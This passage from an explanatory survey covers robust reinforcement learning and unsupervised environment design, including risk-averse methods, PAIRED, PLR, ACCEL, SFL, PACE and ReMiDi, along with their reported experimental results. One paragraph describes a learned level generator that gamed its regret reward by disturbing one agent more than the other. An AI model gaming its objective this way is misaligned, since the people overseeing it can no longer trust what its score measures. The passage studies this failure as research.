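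Clavier and colleagues trained a hopper, a walker and a half-cheetah at normal mass and tested them at half to double that mass. For each robot, some value of the penalty strength k made the policy clearly more robust than a standard algorithm without lowering average performance. The best value was about 5 for the hopper and about 2 for the walker. On the half-cheetah, too strong a penalty lowered the average return. A designer who cannot test the agent in the new conditions would not know which value to use.

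The penalty also made training more stable and raised average performance for the hopper and the walker. Clavier and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they note that returns vary a great deal in these environments.

### Risk aversion together with an adversary

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) combines risk aversion with the kind of adversary that RARL uses. In the paper's driving simulator, the agent controls the car for several steps, then the adversary takes over for several steps. The agent earns small rewards for driving well and loses 2.5 points if the car crashes or gets stuck.

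The agent scores each action by its estimated value minus a penalty for risk. The adversary adds the same term instead of subtracting it, so it prefers risky actions. Pan and colleagues measure risk by training several value estimates on different random samples of the same experience and calculating how much they differ. The estimates differ widely where the agent has had little practice, so this measures a lack of experience rather than luck within a level or variation across levels.

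The adversary joins only after the agent has learned to drive, because the agent never earned any reward when the adversary was present from the start. Pan and colleagues report that the risk-averse agent crashed substantially less often than agents trained without an adversary. This comparison does not separate the effect of risk aversion from that of the adversary.

### A comparison with randomisation and adversaries

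Queeney and Benosman compared their method, RAMU, directly with domain randomisation and adversarial training. RAMU collects data from one unmodified simulator and perturbs the recorded transitions afterwards. If the state changed from s to s′, RAMU generates five alternatives of the form

s + (s′ − s)(1 + x)

with x drawn between −0.2 and 0.2 for each component of the state. If the robot moved 10 cm, for example, the alternatives have it moving between 8 and 12 cm. RAMU estimates the value of each alternative and takes a weighted average that favours the worst. With the setting in the main experiments, the worst of the five gets about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%, instead of 20% each. This is a different risk measure from CVaR, and it gives every alternative some weight. Because RAMU applies it at every step, the equivalent robust problem is rectangular.

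Queeney and Benosman used five simulated control tasks, each with a safety limit on how often the agent may break a rule during an episode. They trained five policies per method and task and tested them under a range of changed conditions. The table shows how often policies stayed within the safety limit. Rewards and safety costs are relative to those of standard safe reinforcement learning, which trains in one unperturbed environment.

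| Training | Within the safety limit | Relative reward | Relative safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, all alternatives weighted equally | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, worse alternatives weighted more | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation of the parameter that changes in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
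| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's gain in safety came from perturbing the transitions rather than from risk aversion. Perturbing them with equal weights raised the share of safe policies by 23 percentage points, and risk aversion added another 6. Domain randomisation got the highest reward when it varied the right parameter, but its training then included some of the test conditions. It barely helped when it varied the wrong parameter. Adversarial training was about as safe as RAMU, with a slightly lower reward, but it used an adversary that replaced 5% of the agent's actions during training, which would be dangerous on a real machine.

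The ranking matches the methods' objectives fairly closely. Domain randomisation, which optimises average reward, had the highest average reward, and the two methods that emphasise bad outcomes had the lowest safety costs. The differences between those two are small and the figures are averages over very different tasks, so the table is weak evidence that either is safer than the other.

### Generating bad episodes instead of waiting for them

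If an algorithm learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, it has to play twenty episodes for each one it uses. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) instead generate bad episodes with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step. They train the model to produce episodes like those the agent has experienced, and their method, AD-RRL, pushes the episode towards a lower return at each step.

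The dual form limits the total increase in an episode's probability to a factor of 1/α. If there are N refinement steps, each may therefore raise the probability by a factor of at most (1/α)^(1/N). The policy then learns from the generated episodes.

Foffano and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks with fixed physics, then tested them with changes to properties such as mass, friction and gravity. In most of these tests, AD-RRL matched or outperformed the other methods, including domain randomisation and a maximin method called M2TD3. Its performance fell under some extreme changes. The researchers suspect this is because the diffusion model, which learns from the original physics, rarely generates episodes that resemble such conditions.

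The comparison with domain randomisation is hard to interpret because the two methods use different learning algorithms. PolyGRAD is a better comparison because Foffano and colleagues built AD-RRL by adding the push towards low returns to this diffusion-based method. They report that AD-RRL performed better than PolyGRAD when the physics changed. In the original environment, where caution might lower scores, the two scored about the same on the hopper (3,280 for AD-RRL against 3,347) and the half-cheetah (4,126 against 3,879), given the spread between runs. AD-RRL scored higher on the walker (4,358 against 3,489).

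### The costs of risk aversion

The most direct drawback is wasted data. With ε = 0.1, *EPOpt* runs 240 episodes but trains on only about 24 of them. An estimate based on a tenth of the data has a random error roughly three times as large, which adds to the instability at small ε. RAMU and AD-RRL avoid discarding episodes, but RAMU requires an assumption about the form of the perturbations, and AD-RRL requires training a diffusion model.

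Caution can also lower the average return, as it did for *EPOpt* at small ε and for the half-cheetah under a strong penalty. The loss was often small, and in some tests there was none. A designer who cares only about the average return and knows that deployment will resemble training has little reason to risk that loss.

Levels that no policy can solve are a problem for CVaR at small α, as they are for maximin. If a tenth of the mazes have no path to the goal, an agent that learns only from the worst tenth of its levels will train entirely on mazes where nothing it does changes its return.

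## How does unsupervised environment design use regret?

A program that looks for training levels with high regret will skip unsolvable mazes because their regret is zero. But regret depends on the highest return achievable in a level, which the designer rarely knows. In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues estimate that return with a second agent that trains on the same levels.

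### How PAIRED works

PAIRED trains three neural networks together. The generator, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary, builds levels. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to deploy, and the antagonist is the second agent, whose returns serve as a yardstick. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The generator proposes a level.
2. The protagonist plays several episodes in it.
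3. The antagonist plays several episodes in the same level.
4. The program subtracts the protagonist's mean return from the antagonist's highest return. The difference is the regret estimate.
5. The learning algorithm updates the generator and the antagonist to raise the estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

Dennis and colleagues found that comparing the antagonist's highest return with the protagonist's mean return made the regret estimate less noisy. But this makes the estimate positive even for two equally skilled agents. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and each agent plays twice and succeeds with probability p. The antagonist's highest return averages 1 − (1 − p)² and the protagonist's mean return averages p, so the expected estimate is p(1 − p). It is highest when each agent succeeds half the time.

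The two agents could also train on their ordinary returns instead of regret, since neither can affect the other's score. Dennis and colleagues tried both, training the generator on regret each time. Agents that trained on ordinary returns learned to solve longer mazes, perhaps because the other agent's luck did not affect their reward. The agents in the transfer tests described below trained on regret.

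### Why the easiest unsolved level pays most

In the PAIRED mazes, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of an episode with a limit of T steps earns

1 − 0.9 × M/T

and an agent that fails earns 0. Suppose the limit is 250 steps, the protagonist cannot yet solve any maze, and the antagonist always takes the shortest route.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret estimate |
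|---|---|---|---|
| No path to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 100 steps away | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Goal 10 steps away | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

At first, the generator gets the most reward from the shortest maze. Once the protagonist can reach that maze's goal in 12 steps, the regret estimate for it falls below 0.01, and the longer maze gives the generator more reward. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to propose harder and harder mazes to get any reward. Jaques and Dennis use this argument to explain how PAIRED produces a curriculum, a sequence of training levels that gradually become more difficult.

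A generator that trains only to lower the protagonist's return has no such incentive. At first, all three mazes are equally good for it because the protagonist earns 0 in each. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the two solvable mazes, the generator's best choice is the one without a path.

The preference for easy levels depends on the reward for speed. If every success earned 1, both solvable mazes in the table would have a regret of 1. But a real antagonist starts untrained, which also favours easy levels because it cannot solve any others at first.

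### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 2, that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold:

- The three networks are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing its own policy alone.
- The generator and the antagonist are jointly a best response to the protagonist, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing together.

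The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player, which makes training a two-player zero-sum game. In equilibrium, each side plays a strategy with the best guaranteed result. For the protagonist, that means the smallest possible maximum regret, because an antagonist that can use any policy can reach the best achievable return in every level.

The second condition is necessary. Suppose that neither agent ever moves and the generator always builds mazes with no path to the goal. The generator cannot gain by building a different maze, because both agents would still fail. Neither agent can gain by learning to navigate, because the mazes have no solution. All three are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist has learned nothing. The regret could rise only if the antagonist learned to navigate and the generator opened a path at the same time.

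Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can still prove that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to zero, so the regret in equilibrium cannot be positive. The generator would choose any level with positive regret, so no such level exists. In the example, this guarantee is useless because the antagonist never moves.

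Training may not reach an equilibrium, since each agent's problem changes whenever the others learn. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that, if the antagonist and the generator fail to coordinate, the protagonist only has to match the antagonist. If the antagonist then stops improving, the generator cannot train the protagonist any further.

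The antagonist may also lack the same skills as the protagonist, because it has trained on the same levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) demonstrates this with mazes that require a key. If neither agent has learned to use the key, both fail and the regret estimate is close to zero, even though a better policy would succeed. The generator is therefore unlikely to build levels where the agents could learn the skill. PAIRED agents did extremely poorly on the paper's hand-designed test levels that required the key.

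### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in mazes with 169 free cells. The generator placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The two agents saw only a five-by-five area and the direction they faced, but their networks had memory. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with domain randomisation and with a minimax generator. The minimax generator had the same design as PAIRED's but was trained without an antagonist, only to lower the agent's return.

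PAIRED's mazes started with short paths and few blocks, then became more complex as the agents improved. The PAIRED protagonist learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained by the other methods. Agents trained with minimax solved mazes with paths about as long as those solved by agents trained with domain randomisation, even when the researchers used several generators and agents for minimax.

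The zero-shot tests used layouts that the researchers had designed by hand. All methods did well in nearly empty mazes. The two hardest layouts, Labyrinth and Maze, separated them clearly:

| Training method | Success in Labyrinth | Success in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax generator | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs with different random seeds. PAIRED therefore succeeded in 20 trials in Labyrinth and 9 in Maze. The minimax generator's five successes in Labyrinth could all have come from one training run. The researchers had also used another labyrinth and another maze to choose training settings, so the type of test was not entirely new.

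*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* later reported that PAIRED did only about as well as domain randomisation in ordinary mazes of this kind.

### The Hopper experiment

Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on the simulated one-legged hopper. The generator added a turning force to each joint at every time step. The agents first trained for 100 iterations without these forces. Over the next 300 iterations, the limit on the added forces rose from a tenth of the agent's own strength to its full strength, and it stayed there.

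Once the limit reached full strength, the minimax generator made the task impossible, and the agent's return stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task solvable without a tighter limit, because the generator received no reward when both agents fell over. In tests with different values of mass and friction, the PAIRED agents were more robust than the minimax agents.

This shows an advantage over a minimax adversary that is too strong. A designer could also avoid that problem by limiting the adversary's force more carefully. The researchers did not compare PAIRED with domain randomisation in this test. Both experiments are small and from 2020, and Jaques and Dennis acknowledge that the mazes are much simpler than real tasks.

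*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another robotics trial, in which Dennis and colleagues let the generator change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode, but training failed. The generator seemed to distinguish between the two agents, and it disturbed the protagonist more strongly while making the task easier for the antagonist. This raised the regret estimate without revealing any weakness in the protagonist. The researchers never fully established how the generator distinguished the agents, but it may have used the states that each tended to visit. In the Hopper experiment, the generator could not treat them differently because it observed only the time step and applied the same forces to both.

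### Why the generator is hard to train

A regret estimate of zero does not distinguish an impossible level from one that is currently too hard for both agents. Early in training, when both agents fail on almost every level, the generator has little to learn from.

Dennis and colleagues also tried a maze generator that filled the grid cell by cell. With it, agents learned to solve mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, down from about 15 with the original design. They suspect that the untrained generator mostly built impossible mazes, so the agents learned nothing and the generator received no useful signal. They recommend a design in which even random choices can produce solvable levels.

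In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) identify three general reasons why the generator's learning problem is difficult:

- The two agents keep changing, so a level that earned a high reward earlier may earn little now.
- The generator receives a reward only after it has finished a level, which makes it hard to tell which of its choices helped.
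- A level can have many parameters. The generator in their mazes has to set more than 169 before it gets any reward.

They also observed two failures. The first is entropy collapse, in which the generator settles too early on a narrow range of designs. In one set of mazes, the generator placed fewer and fewer walls as training went on, and the protagonist did poorly in complex test mazes.

The second failure appeared in a car-racing game, where the generator draws a track by choosing 12 points. The protagonist fell behind the antagonist early on and never caught up. The generator then drew very simple tracks, which the antagonist drove well and the protagonist did not. After five million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive around a simple round track. The generator proposed easy levels that the protagonist failed, roughly as expected from the regret argument. But the argument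 also depends on the protagonist learning from those levels, which did not happen in this game.

### Variants that stabilise training

Gur and colleagues had already changed the regret estimate. They trained agents to fill in forms and navigate websites, which the generator assembled from 40 kinds of parts, such as menus and text boxes. The original PAIRED failed to learn this task, partly because the two agents had similar returns early on and the estimate was close to zero. In their Flexible PAIRED, whichever agent does better serves as the antagonist:

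max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/2

R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' returns. The result is half the absolute difference between them, so it is never negative. A further term encourages the generator to add parts when the better agent's return is positive and to leave them out when it is negative. With both changes, agents succeeded on more than 80% of the easiest test tasks.

Dennis and colleagues had tested the flexible estimate in their mazes, where it did worse than the original estimate. They attribute this to a loss of coordination, since the generator no longer has a fixed partner. The web results suggest that a stronger training signal can matter more than coordination, at least in some tasks.

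Mediratta and colleagues kept the original estimate and changed how the networks learn. Their first change, an entropy bonus, rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. The second, behavioural cloning, trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which can already solve the levels where the protagonist fails. The protagonist then minimises

ordinary loss + c × D(π_A, π)

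where π is the protagonist's policy, π_A is the antagonist's, D measures how far their action probabilities differ, and c sets the strength of the imitation. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

The table gives average results on 20 racetracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits and on 12 test mazes. The agents trained either in mazes with up to 25 wall blocks or in mazes where the maximum varied from 0 to 60. The last row shows the researchers' main comparison method for each task. Robust PLR and ACCEL reuse promising levels instead of training a generator.

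| Training method | Racing: mean return | 25-block training: success | 0–60-block training: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Comparison method | 531 (Robust PLR) | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus substantially improved every result. Imitation helped in some cases and hurt in others, and a different combination was best in each column. Without the bonus, both forms of imitation lowered success after 25-block training from 24% to 18%. The best PAIRED variant clearly beat Robust PLR on the racetracks, where the standard errors were only about 7 points. In the mazes, the best variants came close to the comparison methods but did not beat them.

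A designer would not know in advance which variant to choose. Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings using three of the 20 test tracks and three of the 12 test mazes, so the test levels were not entirely unseen. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) also found mixed results for the variants on simulated four-legged robots.

Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned generator with a program that makes random edits to levels with high regret estimates. On a two-legged walking task, this version of PAIRED did better than the original but worse than ACCEL, which edits levels in the same way but scores them without an antagonist. ACCEL also did better than this version in the mazes. The researchers conclude that ACCEL's score picked out useful mazes better than the gap between two agents did.

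## How are useful training levels found and scored in practice?

Learned level generators are hard to train, so methods that draw or edit levels at random have largely replaced them. These methods score each level by how much the current agent could gain from it, then train the agent on the highest-scoring levels. Their success therefore depends on how well the score picks out useful levels.

### Prioritised level replay

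Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer, which is a stored list of the highest-scoring levels that the agent has met so far. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, treat it as a form of UED in which a random generator proposes levels and a curator selects among them. Their own version, robust PLR or PLR⊥, repeats these steps:

1. The program decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
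2. If it tries a new level, the agent plays a randomly drawn one but does not learn from it.
3. If it replays an old level, it picks one from the buffer, favouring high scores and levels that it has not used recently. The agent plays that level and updates its policy.
4. In both cases, the program calculates a score from the episode. A new level enters a full buffer only if it scores higher than a level already there, which it then replaces.

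The original PLR differs mainly in step 2, where the agent also learns from the new level.

Jiang and colleagues trained agents in mazes and tested them on unfamiliar layouts. After 250 million training steps, agents trained with either version of PLR clearly outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion. In the car-racing game, PLR⊥ did better on the Formula 1 tracks than domain randomisation, PAIRED and the original PLR. It also beat the best earlier agent for the game, using less than 0.25% as many training steps. Replacing the random generator with PAIRED's learned one gave better racing results than PAIRED but worse results than domain randomisation.

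### Why learning from fewer levels can help

PLR⊥ simulates as many episodes as PLR but does not train on all of them, because random levels and selected levels may favour different policies. In a sparse random maze, an agent may find the goal sooner by cutting across open ground than by following a wall, but in a winding maze it may find the goal only by following a wall. If half of the training mazes are random, cutting across can earn more reward on average, so the agent has less incentive to learn the more reliable method. PLR⊥ agents learned to solve mazes by roughly following the right-hand wall.

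Jiang and colleagues put a limit on this effect. Let q be the share of training that uses replayed levels, and let returns lie between B₋ and B₊. If the curator selects levels by their true regret and training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

2(B₊ − B₋)(1 − q)

With returns between 0 and 1, this limit is 1 at q = 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. At q = 0.95, the limit is 0.1. If the agent learns only from replayed levels, the excess is zero and the policy is a minimax regret policy.

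PLR⊥ did significantly better than PLR in the mazes after the same number of policy updates, and on the racetracks after half as many.

As with PAIRED, the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and real programs have to estimate regret. Monette and colleagues (2025) later studied the first problem by analysing the stability and convergence of several UED methods within a single optimisation framework, according to *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

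### Editing levels that already work

PLR can select only from what its random generator happens to produce. In a large level space, a random draw may almost never yield a level of the right difficulty, especially once the agent has become skilled. ACCEL, the method of Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, builds on levels that have already scored well:

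1. The program fills part of the buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. The agent trains on a level from the buffer, as in PLR⊥.
3. The program makes a few random edits to that level, for example by adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
4. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the program stores the level if its score is high enough.

Editing good levels to find more works if small edits usually change regret only a little, so that a good level has other good levels close to it. Edits can also add variety. In one case, three descendants of the same maze looked alike at the start but required the agent to explore in different directions, so a memorised route would not have solved them all.

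Parker-Holder and colleagues found that ACCEL agents solved nearly all of their hand-designed test mazes, measured by the average of the middle half of the results, and PLR agents scored below 80%. In much larger mazes of 51 by 51 cells, ACCEL succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR in 25%, while the other methods failed. With a simulated two-legged walker crossing stumps, pits and stairs, ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible performance, nearly three times PLR's result. The researchers suspect that agents under the other methods trained on too many hopeless levels, where an agent may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

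The comparison counted policy updates rather than simulation steps, but this made little difference. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) lists 369 million steps for ACCEL and 327 million for PLR in the mazes, and 2.07 billion for ACCEL and 1.96 billion for PLR on the walker. Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested PLR with editing but without the simple starting levels. Editing improved results in both environments, while starting with simple levels mattered more for the walker than for the mazes.

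ACCEL trains one agent to handle many levels, whereas POET, an earlier evolutionary method, trains a population of agents that each specialise in one difficult course. Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated six of POET's hardest settings for the walker and tested ACCEL's agents on them. The agents rarely succeeded, although in nine of ten training runs the agent solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. ACCEL used less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps. The comparison was also slightly unfair to ACCEL, because each POET agent had to solve one fixed course, while ACCEL's agents faced a new course with the same settings on each attempt.

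### How the scores work

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist whose return they can compare with the agent's, so they estimate regret from the agent's own experience. Both of the usual estimates use a value function V, a network that predicts the agent's return from its current observation onwards. The agent already trains this network to help it learn.

Positive value loss measures how far results exceed the prediction. At each step t, the program calculates the prediction error

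δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and oₜ the observation. It adds up the errors from that step onwards, counting later ones less:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The score is the average of max(Aₜ, 0) over the episode. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. At λ = 1, Aₜ is the return the agent received from step t onwards minus the return the network predicted.

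Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) scores a level by the average of R_max − V(oₜ) over the episode, where R_max is the best return the agent has ever achieved in the level and V(oₜ) is the predicted return. It avoids some of the bias of positive value loss, because a past success still counts even if the policy has since got worse.

A third score, learnability, needs no value function. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) interprets p as the chance of a successful episode to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. Learnability is also the variance of the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0. PAIRED's regret estimate has the same expected value when two equally skilled agents each play the level twice.

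A simple case shows how the scores are related. Suppose a success gives a reward of 1, a failure gives 0, γ and λ are both 1, and the network correctly predicts a return of p throughout the episode. A success has probability p and exceeds the prediction by 1 − p, while a failure adds nothing, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p).

| Success rate p in a solvable level | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability |
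|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never solved) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

With perfect predictions, positive value loss equals learnability, and MaxMC equals true regret in any level the agent has solved at least once. None of the three scores can identify a solvable level that the agent has never solved.

Wrong predictions distort this ranking. If the network predicts 0.6 for a level that the agent always solves, positive value loss is 0.4. That is higher than the 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, even though the agent has nothing left to learn in the level it always solves.

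### Do the scores find useful levels?

Rutherford and colleagues checked the scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates around obstacles using distance readings. They used a trained PLR agent to collect 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that many solved levels received high scores. The researchers suspect that poor value predictions are the cause, since the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

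They conclude that the usual estimates track success rate rather than regret. However, the measured link with success rate was weak, and the test covered only one agent in one environment. The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence that the scores fail in practice. The table gives averages over all of training.

| Levels in the buffer | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
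|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The highest possible learnability is 0.25. PLR and ACCEL agents therefore spent much of their training on levels that they could already solve.

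### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose a method that measures learnability directly, called Sampling for Learnability (SFL):

1. The program draws a large number of random levels, 5,000 by default.
2. The current agent plays each of them for a fixed number of steps without learning, and the program records its success rate p.
3. The program keeps the levels with the highest p(1 − p).
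4. For the next 50 or so policy updates, the agent trains on levels from this list, in some settings mixed with new random ones.
5. The program discards the list and starts again.

The large sample is necessary because levels of intermediate difficulty are rare. Across all the random levels SFL drew, the median success rate was 99% and the mean learnability was only 0.01. In JaxNav, SFL kept 100 of 5,000 levels.

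Hand-designed test levels reflect their designers' choices, so the researchers added a test based on CVaR. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels and had each agent play every level ten times to find the fraction of levels where it did worst. Each agent then replayed its worst levels, so that bad luck in the first ten episodes would not count against it. The test levels come from the same kind of generator as the training levels, so the test measures the worst results within the training distribution, not transfer to a different one.

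With a single robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar success rates over the whole set of levels, but SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on the worst levels. In the usual grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed layouts, but SFL did best on the worst random ones. With four robots in JaxNav, PLR and ACCEL did not beat domain randomisation, while SFL beat all three. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world in which the rules and goals vary as well as the layout.

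To test whether regret itself was at fault, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL on levels known to be solvable, using the score 1 − p, which is close to true regret on such levels. It performed as well as learnability in single-robot JaxNav. When the random draws also included impossible levels, the same score performed badly because those levels received the highest value, 1. The fault therefore lay mainly in the estimates of regret. PLR and ACCEL also performed better when they scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC.

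Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. A version of SFL that treated all other levels as equally useful still outperformed PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, though by less than full SFL did. The success rate at which the score peaked mattered little unless it was close to 1. In JaxNav, a peak at 0.6 did slightly better than one at 0.5.

SFL needs a fast simulator. With the JaxNav settings, each search for new levels takes 10 million steps, while the 50 policy updates that follow use about 6.6 million. The search still added little time because the program ran thousands of levels in parallel and made no policy updates during the search. A full JaxNav run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL. On a slow simulator, the same search could take longer than the training. SFL also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and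 no randomness in the environment. For other tasks, the researchers suggest scoring levels by the variance of returns, but they did not test this.

### Scoring a level by how much it changes the policy

Yuan and colleagues propose a score that needs neither a value function nor a success rate. PACE, short for Parameter Change Environment Design, performs a trial policy update on each new level, measures how far the network's weights moved, and then discards the update. The score is

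(1/h) × ‖w_new − w_old‖²

where w_old and w_new are the weights before and after the update, and h is the step size.

A single small step along the gradient g, the direction that raises the return most steeply, changes the weights by hg and raises the return in that level by roughly g · hg, or h‖g‖². Since g is the change in weights divided by h, this equals the score. Li and colleagues had earlier measured improvement directly by comparing returns in a level before and after an update, but that requires extra episodes, and the difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either one.

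Yuan and colleagues present their derivation as motivation, not an exact account of training. Their learning algorithm reuses each batch of data several times and limits the size of its updates, so the weights do not follow the gradient exactly. The score is also noisy. Even when the agent has nothing left to learn from a level, random differences between episodes can still move the weights, and because the score squares the change, errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. A large improvement in one level also does not imply an improvement in others.

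The researchers tested PACE on 12 hand-designed mazes and on 20 levels of Craftax, a survival game with several floors, many kinds of enemies and long-term objectives. Each figure in the table is an average over ten training runs.

| Training method | Mazes: success | Craftax: reward |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 59.9% | 27.7 |
| PLR | 70.1% | 25.4 |
| PLR⊥ | 65.0% | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | 65.0% | 22.7 |
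| PACE | 82.8% | 31.2 |

PACE had the highest average in both environments and solved 72.3% of the 51-by-51-cell mazes. But Yuan and colleagues used the same test levels to choose settings such as buffer size, so the levels were not truly held out and the results may be too favourable. They also did not compare PACE with SFL.

The other rows do not support the earlier rankings. ACCEL did no better than PLR⊥ in the mazes, and domain randomisation beat all three replay methods in Craftax. PLR did better than PLR⊥ in both environments, which goes against the argument for learning from fewer levels. However, the two methods also scored levels differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from fewer levels.

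### When regret cannot fall any further

Even a perfect estimate of regret can direct training to the wrong levels. In the earlier example, the agent has to guess in the two identical-looking T-mazes, so it has more regret there than it could have in any ordinary maze. A program that always picks the level with the highest regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and give it almost no practice in ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

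A different score does not necessarily solve the problem. An agent that guesses at random solves each T-maze half the time, which gives both mazes the highest possible learnability. PACE would also give them a positive score, because training on either maze alone would teach the agent to prefer that maze's correct side, making it worse at the other maze.

Beukman and colleagues instead change the objective. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, works in rounds:

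1. The agent trains on the levels with the highest regret until the largest regret stops falling.
2. The program sets those levels aside and fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them.
3. The program looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels that the agent can distinguish from those set aside.
4. The agent trains on these levels but changes its behaviour only in situations that the fixed part does not cover.
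5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the new levels.

In theory, the policy keeps its minimax regret guarantee throughout, and no round can raise the largest regret among the remaining levels. In practice, the program runs each round for a fixed number of steps and stops after a few rounds. It also uses a single network for all situations, so it only approximately preserves the behaviour from earlier rounds.

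The researchers compared ReMiDi with PLR⊥, giving PLR⊥ the exact regret instead of an estimate. In one game, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. When the answer was hidden, both methods succeeded about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever, while PLR⊥'s agent failed because it had trained almost entirely on levels that hid the answer. In tests with four simulated robots, some levels required walking and others required guessing an arbitrary action. ReMiDi's agents walked much better. For example, the four-legged ant averaged a return of 257, compared with −50 for PLR⊥, and the two-legged walker averaged 344, compared with 126.

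Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to include regret that no policy can remove, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well in every level. In others, errors in the usual regret estimates may have kept the program from concentrating on levels with irreducible regret, so more accurate estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also depends on identifying which sequences of observations can occur in which levels. The program could do this exactly in the test environments, but that may be impractical in more complex ones.

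### When the curriculum gives the wrong odds

Selecting levels also changes how often the agent meets each one. This matters when the agent cannot observe some feature of the level and has to act on probabilities. Suppose the agent cannot see which side of a T-maze the goal is on, and in deployment it is on the left in 90% of mazes. If a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns −1, always turning left earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, while guessing earns 0. But an agent that always turns left has a regret of 2 when the goal is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. A program that selects levels with high regret will show it many more right-hand mazes than it will meet in deployment, which teaches it to stop turning left.

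*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. "Aleatoric" refers to features that are random, such as which side the goal is on. Drawing those features at their true frequencies would remove the bias but also prevent the program from choosing levels that suit the agent.

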